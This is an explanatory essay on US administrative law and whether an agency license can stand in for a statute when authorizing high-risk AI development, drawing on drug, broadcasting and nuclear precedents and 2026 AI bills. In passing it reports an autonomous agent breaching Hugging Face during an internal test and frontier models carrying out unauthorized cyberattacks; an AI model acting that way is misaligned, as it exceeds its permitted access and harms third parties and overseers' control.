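# Can an agency license replace a statute as authority for high-risk AI development?

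## What is the difference between a license and a statute that authorizes an activity?

A license, or permit, is permission that a government agency gives, case by case, to do something the law otherwise forbids. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as an act of Congress. Governments use both to allow dangerous activities. Congress can pass a statute authorizing a particular dam, or it can forbid the sale of new drugs in general and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which ones may be sold. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several laws that would require companies to get permission before they build or release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These proposals raise the old question of how much the legislature must decide itself and how much it can leave to an agency.

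Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets the basic rules for federal agencies, nearly any authority of the US government counts as an agency, but not Congress or the courts. The Act defines a license broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission", so what a scheme is called matters little.

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) sets a stricter six-part test for a permit. A statute must give the agency the power to permit, expressly or by implication. The act of permitting must be administrative, the agency must have discretion over it, and courts must be able to review it. The agency must actually grant permission, rather than merely fail to object. The permitted activity must be one that a statute would otherwise prohibit.

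On this test, every license depends on an earlier statute. So asking whether a license can replace a statute means asking how specific the earlier statute must be. It could be a law about AI, a law about dangerous technology in general, or a law Congress passed decades ago for another purpose.

"Statutory authorization" can mean two things. A legislature can authorize the activity itself, such as a particular company building a dam at a particular site, or it can authorize an agency to decide whether to allow the activity. Lawyers call the second delegation, and they call the statute that does it enabling legislation. LSU Law's *The Delegation Problem* explains that early Supreme Court decisions treated delegation as a problem to the extent that it moved lawmaking power to the executive branch, and that the Court wanted enabling legislation specific enough to limit the agency's discretion.

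### How a licensing law works

A typical licensing law has four parts: a general prohibition, a power to lift it, a standard for deciding when to lift it, and a procedure.

In US drug law, Congress sets the standard and the procedure by statute, and the FDA decides on individual drugs. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing it for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes the case and Congress's response. The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required evidence of effectiveness as well as safety and extended the period to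 180 days.

Where the licensing law specifies little procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act supplies some. An agency must decide an application within a reasonable time. Before it starts proceedings to revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A holder who applies for renewal in time keeps the old license until the agency decides.

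Biber and Ruhl distinguish specific permits from general permits. Under a specific permit, the activity is prohibited until the agency approves the individual applicant. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category in advance, and anyone who qualifies may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the approval. "License" here means a specific permit. Specific permits are slow and expensive, and Biber and Ruhl think they are justified mainly where the possible harm or benefit is large and the agency can improve the outcome by tailoring conditions to the case. General permits suit activities that each carry little risk. If the worries about advanced AI are even roughly right, specific permits suit it better.

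Local, state and federal agencies issue millions of permits, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. In the 1990s the law professor Richard Epstein attacked permit systems, in which a legislature bans an activity and then lets officials grant exceptions on their own terms. In the original 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited*, a reply to Epstein, Biber and Ruhl concede that he was accurate to call permitting an "enormous power in the state".

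### Why training an AI model needs no approval today

Private conduct is lawful unless some law forbids it. Nobody needs permission to write a novel or start a software company, and the same default applies to AI. In 2024, *Certified Safe* stated that any US firm was free to train a model of any size, at any level of risk, subject only to some liability for negligence.

There is still no general requirement to get approval before training an AI model. A November 2026 summary of a post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the bills in Congress as not yet law. Some states have gone further. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)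 also finds that the laws in these three states center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws impose real duties, but they do not require developers to wait for approval.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The text in the Federal Register states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models.

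An agency cannot create a license requirement on its own authority. The Administrative Procedure Act classes such a requirement as a "sanction", along with fines and seizures of property, and an agency may impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and as the law authorizes. The government's 1947 commentary on the Act, in its chapter *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, interprets this limit as a general ban on unauthorized agency action. The Supreme Court said in *Federal Election Comm’n v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorizes it to do so by statute.

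This holds even in industries that agencies regulate heavily. In the D.C. Circuit's *Duke Power Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1968), Duke, an electric utility, had acquired facilities from Clemson, and the Commission argued that the deal needed its approval. The relevant section of the statute listed three activities for which a utility needed the Commission's authorization. The court reasoned that Duke, though a regulated utility, needed approval only if its purchase was one of the transactions Congress had covered.

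The first question about any AI license is whether a law lets the agency require it. Whether a given company should get one matters only if the answer is yes. If no law forbids the activity, the agency's approval removes no prohibition, and a company that proceeds without it breaks no licensing rule.

### Four arrangements

Approvals can be ranked roughly by how much the legislature has decided before the activity begins, from most to least.

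1. Project-specific approval by the legislature. Lawmakers vote on a named project or facility, as when Congress approves a dam at a particular bend in a river.

2. A license under a statute written for that activity. Lawmakers set the prohibition and the standard, and an agency handles the cases. New drugs work this way, and so do nuclear reactors.

3. A license under an older or more general statute. The Environmental Protection Agency used the Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote with ordinary air pollution in mind, to require permits for greenhouse gases. The agency then needed a further rule, the Tailoring Rule, to limit who had to apply, because the permit system would otherwise have broken down.

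4. Approval with no statute behind it. A festival organizer clears the plans with the police chief in a town where no ordinance requires a permit. The chief's blessing may be well worth having, but it is not a license in the strict sense.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. On December 3 officials met with the signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is oversight more than approval. The government went further with releases during 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing, meaning control that works like a license requirement although no law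 calls it one.

The two arrangements can also conflict. In the Flood Control Act of 1944, Congress approved a plan for the Roanoke River Basin that included eleven sites for development. The Federal Power Commission later licensed a private company to build a hydroelectric station at one of them, Roanoke Rapids in North Carolina. The Secretary of the Interior and a group of rural electric cooperatives objected that Congress, by approving the plan, had reserved all eleven sites for public construction and removed the Commission's power to license them. The Supreme Court upheld the license in 1953. Its decision depended on what Congress had meant by approving the plan, and disputes about licenses usually depend on how a statute is read.

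One AI proposal would use two of the arrangements. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate. Smaller companies would get a charter from a new federal authority. Jayapal evidently considers an agency's permission sufficient only for the smaller companies.

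### Three senses of "substitute"

Whether a license can substitute for a vote of the legislature depends on what the vote was supposed to achieve.

The difference might be legal power. Whether an agency may require and grant a license at all depends on the statutes and how courts read them.

The difference may lie in what the approval legally protects its holder from. A license lifts a prohibition, but it does not necessarily take away the right of people injured by the licensed activity to sue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a proposal on November 30, 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models. Under it, companies would remain liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) even when they follow the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A legislature could instead grant immunity. Courts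 also review the two differently. Opponents of a license can generally challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, for instance on the ground that the agency ignored the evidence. Congress is not an agency under that Act, so opponents of a statute would need something like a constitutional objection instead.

Or it might be legitimacy, meaning whether the right people made the decision in a way that those who bear the risk have reason to accept. Senator Elizabeth Warren appealed to something like this in December 2026 when she told the press, AP reported, that Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation". A lawyer can't settle this by pointing to a clause in a statute, because someone may think that Congress clearly did delegate the power and that it should not have.

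A company could hold a valid license and still lose a lawsuit over harm its model causes. It could also face the complaint that no elected official agreed to the risk.

### Permission to train and permission to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) include danger in their definition, which covers highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They acknowledge that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation. As a first approximation, they suggest looking at models whose training uses a very large amount of computing power, which a regulator can measure before the model exists.

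To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through many computer chips. This produces the weights, a set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Releasing the model means giving others access to it, whether through a chatbot, a paid connection for other software, or weights that anyone can download. A developer would need a training license before building the model and a release license before letting others use it.

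The release license is the more familiar idea because it resembles drug approval. The company develops the product, tests it, and shows the results to the regulator before selling it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the week before December 4, 2026, would require this kind of approval.

The argument for regulating training as well as release is that a model can do harm before anybody releases it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can take a model before release, that developers use models internally and try them on small groups first, and that some models may never be meant for the public. A trained model amounts to a single computer file, as *Certified Safe* notes, so whoever copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it.

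In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A release license would not yet have applied to that model. This incident seems to merit more weight than the hypothetical cases, though a training license would have helped only if its conditions covered how OpenAI ran its tests.

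Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions such as security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They also cite precedents for control at the development stage: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the US government and submit to inspections. *Certified Safe* proposes using both kinds of license in sequence. A developer would first obtain authorization to train, based on a timeline, estimates of the model's capabilities, and agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would then run experiments to show that the finished model met them. The most drastic version now in Congress is the Ban Superintelligence Act. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats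 Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would grant permission under the act to work on "advanced" AI and would decide what counts as "advanced".

Licensing has serious drawbacks. Permits tend to favor incumbents because paperwork and legal fees are much the same for small and large applicants, and a badly designed training license could slow safety research along with other work. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of the day, and justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. The requirement for evidence of harm is much easier to meet now that, as AP reports, frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

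A law could also require permission at points other than training and release. A company can train a model and, without ever releasing it, use it to build the next one. Amodei's proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable model may be used this way. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

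## When do US courts require a clear statute behind an agency's licensing power?

A company that does not want to apply for a license can sue the agency and argue that no law lets the agency require one. A US court then asks up to three questions.

1. Did Congress give the agency this power, on the court's own reading of the statute?
2. Is the power so significant that Congress must have granted it clearly?
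3. If Congress did grant it, did Congress also give the agency a principle to follow in using it?

If an agency loses a challenge to its licensing power, the consequences depend on why it lost. If the statute does not grant the power, or does not grant it clearly enough, Congress can pass a clearer one and the agency can try again. If Congress granted the power without any guidance, the grant is unconstitutional, and Congress has to decide more of the matter itself. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lack of guidance only twice, both times in 1935, so a challenger usually does better to argue about what the statute grants.

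### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years agencies had an advantage in that argument. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency, even if the court preferred another. The case concerned the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Court found the term ambiguous and deferred to the EPA. In effect, this deference gave agencies considerable influence over who needed their permission.

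The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority. They reasoned that an ambiguity is often an accident of drafting and gives no reason to think Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. They added that deference makes least sense when the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power. The D.C. Circuit took much the same approach to Duke Power's purchase in 1968, sixteen years before *Chevron*.

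A court may still give weight to an agency's interpretation of a statute, especially one the agency adopted soon after Congress passed the law and has applied consistently since. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. The court then determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

For licensing, this mostly means that courts decide who needs a license, while agencies decide who gets one. A court decides whether a permit law covers a factory because that is a question of law. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to defer to the agency on questions of fact or policy, such as whether the factory's filters are good enough.

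The difficult statutes combine a grant of discretion to the agency with a term that courts can interpret, such as a law requiring a license for any machine the agency considers dangerous. The agency will claim that Congress left it to decide which machines are dangerous, and the company will reply that a judge can determine what "dangerous" means. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how to police such grants of discretion among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open.

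### When general words are not enough

Courts sometimes reject an agency's reading of a statute even when it fits the words. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), Justice Scalia wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" when it gives an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court made this a requirement of "clear congressional authorization" and called it the major questions doctrine.

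According to Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, the major questions doctrine matters when the government relies on a generally worded statute that covers the power it wants but doesn't mention that power specifically. The government would ordinarily win such a case. If the statute's words don't cover the power at all, the government loses without the doctrine.

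The government lost all four of these cases:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | halting evictions nationwide | nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | a vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | moving the country's power supply away from coal | billions of dollars in compliance costs |
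| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | power to "waive or modify" student aid rules | canceling student debt | $430 billion |

In *West Virginia*, nobody doubted that the EPA could require coal plants to run more cleanly. But the agency had also counted a shift from coal to gas and renewable energy as a "system" for reducing emissions. The word can be read that way, but the Court did not believe that Congress had used it, in a little-used section of the Clean Air Act, to let the agency choose the nation's energy mix. A licensing agency could face the same problem, because power to set safety conditions for an industry does not obviously include power to decide whether the industry may exist.

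No decision sets a figure above which a question becomes major, and Kavanaugh has said that the doctrine does not require Congress to use any particular words. He, Gorsuch and Barrett have all read the cases as depending on about four considerations. A court becomes suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old statute, and more so if the agency never claimed the power before. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, had gone half a century without issuing a public health rule like its vaccine mandate. A subject outside the agency's usual work also counts against it, as housing does for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Court also doubts that Congress would put a great power in an obscure or subsidiary provision.

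An agency can pass this test. In January 2022, on the same day it blocked OSHA's mandate, the Court allowed another one for millions of health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. That statute did not mention vaccines either. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services a general power to set safety requirements for health care facilities. But these facilities were used to this sort of rule, and regulating patient safety was the department's job. The two decisions suggest that size alone does not invalidate a rule if it is close enough to what the agency has always done.

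### How much guidance Congress must give

Even if the statute grants this authority, a challenger can argue that Congress gave the agency too much power. The Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass that power on, but it may leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a law.

The Court's test for telling these apart comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). An importer challenged a law that let the president adjust customs duties, within limits, to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

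Two New Deal provisions failed the test in 1935. The provision in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, with no guidance on when to do so. The one in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for practically any trade, with very little guidance on what a code should contain.

The most useful precedent for licensing is *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The Communications Act of 1934 required broadcasters to get a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was to grant one if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC announced that it would refuse licenses to stations whose contracts gave the national networks too much control over their programs. The networks argued, among other things, that the statutory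 standard was so vague that it amounted to no standard, but the Supreme Court upheld the scheme.

Judges read "public interest," which excludes very little on its own, together with the surrounding statute. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, quotes the Court's later explanation that the surrounding statute "supplied the content necessary" to meet the test. In 1943, that statute dealt with allocating scarce radio frequencies, and Congress had separately empowered the FCC to make special rules for stations that belonged to networks.

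That explanation comes from the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the FCC to collect contributions from telephone companies and spend them on affordable service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2% of the companies' relevant revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress must set a rate or cap for any tax an agency collects.

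Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. She wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency should pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress must give more guidance to an agency whose decisions affect the whole national economy than to one that is defining "country elevators" for storing grain. Here Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which Kagan read as both a floor and a ceiling. Congress had also named the beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. Kagan argued against requiring a numerical limit because that rule would strike down tight conditions that lacked a number and uphold a cap too high to constrain anyone.

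The case also bears on licensing laws that rely on outside auditors. A private company owned by an association of telephone companies prepared the financial projections that the FCC used to set its charge. The Court accepted this because the FCC appointed the company's board, reviewed its figures and made the final decision. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules binding on their competitors. So Congress can probably let a private evaluator advise on a license application, but a law that let the evaluator decide would risk being struck down.

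### A permit case from start to finish

*Utility Air* shows how the three questions are related. The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of "any air pollutant", where "large" means emitting 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the program and the type of plant. Only sizable industrial plants emit that much soot or sulfur dioxide, but a big building with a boiler may emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA therefore needed its Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons.

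*Did Congress grant the power?* In 2014 the Court rejected the EPA's respectable argument that the Act's permit provisions covered greenhouse gases, which the Court had held in 2007 to fall within the Act's general definition of "air pollutant." It held that the phrase had a narrower meaning in the permit provisions because the wider one made the programs unworkable, and that the EPA could not fix the problem by replacing numbers Congress had written into the law. The EPA lost even though *Chevron* was still in force and any permissible reading of the statute would have been enough. It would be unlikely to do better now that courts require the best reading.

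The EPA needed a clear statutory grant, not just a general phrase, because its interpretation of decades-old provisions would have given it authority over what the Supreme Court described as "millions of small sources", including shops, apartment buildings, schools and churches.

The Court did not need to ask whether Congress had supplied a principle to guide the agency, but a statute containing the Tailoring Rule's terms would seem to meet that requirement easily. It would have specified the gases, the threshold and the kind of pollution control that a permit must require, which is much more guidance than the FCC had in 1943. Congress could have created the permit requirement but had not done so.

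The Court still let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed a permit because of their ordinary pollution. An agency claims less power when it adds a condition to a license a company already needs than when it requires a license from a company that didn't need one before.

### The 2026 tariff decision

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. This 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

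Only Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion are the opinion of the Court. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined these parts, which cover the facts, Congress's control over taxation, and the meaning of the statute. They rely on a close reading of the law. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to imports, such as blocking or prohibiting them, and never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's interpretation would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

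Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett supported Parts II-A-2 and III, which apply the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. They also used the government's own claim that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion as evidence against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that this reasoning is not binding precedent, though it may indicate how the justices will approach later cases.

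The government asked for two exceptions to the doctrine, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. It argued that Congress writes emergency statutes broadly on purpose, so courts should read them broadly. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, and that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. He also refused to apply a foreign affairs exception to tariffs, because the president has no constitutional power of his own to impose them in peacetime. He did not decide whether such an exception could apply to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

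Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the doctrine unnecessary. She paired IEEPA's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction they apply to and counted 99 possible actions. Apart from regulating imports, the action in dispute, none of them raises revenue, so she thought it would be odd if that one did. She also observed that Congress always sets limits when it delegates tariff power, such as a maximum rate of 15% or a maximum duration of 150 days. Jackson wrote separately that the committee reports on the law confirmed this interpretation.

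Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a court upheld it in 1975 under the same words in an earlier statute. Congress reused those words in IEEPA in 1977, and Kavanaugh thought everyone would have understood them to include tariffs. He also found it strange that a president could block every import from China but not impose a one-dollar tariff on them. He accepted that the tariffs were a major matter, but thought that IEEPA clearly authorized them and that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

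Three justices rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, three would have adopted one, and three did not need to decide. The emergency point is firmer because *Nebraska* was a majority decision. Despite the 3–3–3 split, six justices would probably be willing to apply the doctrine in a dispute over a license for purely domestic activity. The three dissenters support it in domestic cases, and Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent.

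The decision limited licensing much less than tariffs. IEEPA expressly lets the president act through "licenses", and Kagan thought that quotas and quarantines fit comfortably among the powers it grants. Kavanaugh worried that the reasoning of the three-justice opinion would rule out quotas as well. The majority declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports, which remains unsettled.

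### Is the demand for clarity justified?

Gorsuch's best argument in his *Learning Resources* concurrence is that when it is unclear whether Congress has granted the president a power, the Supreme Court should prefer the mistake that is easier to undo. If the Court wrongly denies the power, Congress can grant it by an ordinary bill, which the president will be glad to sign. But if the Court wrongly finds that Congress has granted it, Congress needs a new law to take it back. The president will probably veto that law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

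He also argues that the rule is old. One of his examples is an 1857 licensing case from Alabama. The charter of the town of Cahaba allowed it to license liquor sellers, and the town set the fee at $1,000. James Burnett did not buy a license, so the town fined him and then imprisoned him when he didn't pay the fine. A court sided with Burnett, reasoning that such a high fee amounted to a ban and that the charter did not expressly grant a power to ban. Even an explicit power to license an activity may therefore not allow an agency to stop it altogether.

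Barrett defends the doctrine on more modest grounds, as part of reading any instruction sensibly. Her example is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and asks her to make sure the children have fun. Two days at an amusement park with a night in a hotel would be fun, but it isn't what the parent meant. Gorsuch answers that the example works only because the babysitter is acting for somebody else, just as he argues agencies act for Congress.

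Critics of the major questions doctrine argue that judges who demand a specific grant for anything important defeat the delegation Congress chose. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan argued that Congress uses general words because legislators often know too little to regulate a subject well and cannot predict how circumstances will change, so they leave the matter to people who can keep up with it. She also accused the Court of inventing the doctrine. Barrett accepts the doctrine but shares some of this unease about Gorsuch's version. If the Constitution lets Congress grant a power and the best reading of the statute is that Congress did so, she does not see why judges should stand in the way.

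Gorsuch's point about vetoes seems right about the direction of the risk, but it assumes that Congress will act when a power is needed. Congress often doesn't, and his rule then leaves a hazard that nobody regulates. How bad that is depends on the hazard and how quickly it arrives, which a judge is not well placed to assess.

The nondelegation test attracts the opposite complaint, that courts are too lenient. Schoenbrod (2025), a professor emeritus at New York Law School, makes this case in the Cato Institute's *Supreme Court's Job After FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Under the test, how much guidance Congress must give an agency depends on the size of the economic effect, and judges have no scale for measuring either. As a result, he argues, federal courts have done nothing to limit delegation for almost a century, and legislators have been able to avoid decisions that voters elected them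 to make.

Courts rarely strike down a statute under this test. Its defenders can reply that Congress has delegated broad powers since the founding. Thomas's dissent in *Learning Resources* cites a 1790 law that let the president make any rules he chose for people licensed to trade with Native American tribes. But Thomas treats this as a matter of external relations, and would be stricter about rules that affect the life, liberty or property of people at home. He, Gorsuch and Alito also dissented in *Consumers' Research*. Notice & Comment points out that all three main opinions in that case stressed that the guidance Congress gives should be proportionate to the power it delegates, and suggests that lower courts may develop the idea. A challenge to a licensing law for a technology used across the economy would be a natural case in which to do so.

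### What a licensing law has to contain

These rules restrict implied licensing powers much more than broad but explicit ones. If Congress forbids an activity without a license, names the agency and states what the license is for, it can leave much to the agency's judgment. The broadcasting law of 1934 included little more than this as a standard for granting licenses, and the courts upheld it. A law on frontier models could probably let the agency choose the technical thresholds and safety tests, provided that Congress wrote the prohibition and the purpose. Since the stakes would be far larger than in most licensing laws, Congress would be wise to add factors for the agency to weigh and limits on what it may demand.

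An agency that inferred the same licensing requirement from a general power to protect consumers or promote safety would be in a much weaker position. Even if it persuaded a court that the statute's wording was broad enough, it would have to explain why Congress had said nothing about licensing a major industry, and agencies have mostly lost that argument since 2021.

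## Can a broad statute license a new kind of hazard?

When Congress passes a broad licensing law, someone will eventually apply to do something Congress didn't foresee. The agency then has to decide whether the law covers the new activity, and a court may have to decide whether the agency was right. US nuclear power is a good test of how much such a law can cover, because Congress wrote the nuclear licensing law in 1954, before a civilian nuclear industry existed.

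### What the Atomic Energy Act decides

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bans anyone in the United States from manufacturing, possessing, using, importing or exporting a "utilization or production facility" without a license, with an exception for military work (U.S. Code, *Atomic Energy Licenses*, 2015). The term covers nuclear reactors and plants that make nuclear material such as plutonium. An unlicensed reactor is illegal even if it is perfectly safe. The Act gave the licensing power to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in 1974 Congress moved it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

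The Act gives much less detail about safety. The Commission may not issue a license if, "in the opinion of the Commission", doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or would endanger public health and safety. Before it lets a reactor operate, it must find that the reactor will give the public "adequate protection". License holders must follow whatever safety standards the Commission sets by rule. Congress did not specify a maximum dose of radiation, a minimum distance from a city or an acceptable chance of an accident. The Act's definitions section defines "common defense and security" only as the common defense and security of the United States, and it does not define health and safety.

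Congress was more precise about other things. A commercial license can last at most forty years before renewal, and foreign companies and governments may not own or control a licensed reactor. For decades, the Commission also had to ask the Attorney General whether a proposed commercial plant would harm competition. Congress evidently found ownership rules easier to settle than technical requirements such as the thickness of a reactor's walls.

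### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from the center of Toledo. The design was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that would produce about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it consumed. The AEC's expert advisory committee submitted a report that the Supreme Court later called "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The AEC still granted a construction permit that August. It held no public hearing, because the law did not then require one. The permit let the company build the reactor but not operate it until it had shown that the final design was safe.

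Three labor unions, including the United Automobile Workers, intervened to oppose the permit. After long hearings, the AEC kept the permit in force. For the purposes of a provisional permit, it found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, but it acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. The unions argued that the AEC had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

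The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), with two dissents. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Act requires a finding of adequate protection for an operating license, while the section on construction permits sets no safety test. Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure, and the AEC could leave its definitive finding to the last step. Brennan thought this sensible because the technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked unsolvable at the time of the application.

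Brennan also relied on what Congress had done since 1954. The Act required a special Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to hold hearings on the industry in every session. The committee had heard about the AEC's procedure many times and had never suggested changing it. Brennan admitted that reading meaning into Congress's failure to act is often "shaky business," but he thought that here the failure amounted to approval.

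The D.C. Circuit's second ground was that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. Brennan found nothing about compelling reasons in the statute. Under the statute's broad standard, the location was one more fact for the AEC to weigh.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the order of the steps would decide the outcome. Once a company has spent millions on a reactor, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry during the 1954 debate and proposed an amendment to address it, but he withdrew it after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. The majority thought this exchange was about hearings and notice, but Douglas thought it was about safety. He called the Court's interpretation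 "a light-hearted approach" to what he considered the most dangerous process ever conceived.

The majority answered the point about money by noting that the AEC had conceded it could not consider the company's investment when it ruled on the operating license. The company was building at its own risk. Even with a license, it would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each stage. These are real safeguards, but a rule against considering sunk costs is hard to enforce because nobody can see what influenced a commissioner's decision.

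Requiring one license to train an AI model and another to release it would create the same two-step process and the same problem. The momentum could be greater, because a model is useful to its developer and worth stealing as soon as it is trained, whereas a finished reactor does little until its owner is allowed to run it. A law that copied the nuclear sequence would have to make more of the safety decision before training.

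### Which dangers the agency must consider

A broad standard also lets the agency decide which hazards to leave out of its review. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the AEC had to consider the danger that nearby Cuba might bomb the reactors at any time until 2011, the end of the plant's expected operation. The AEC refused to hear evidence on the subject, and while the case was pending it adopted a rule that applicants need not design their reactors to withstand enemy attack.

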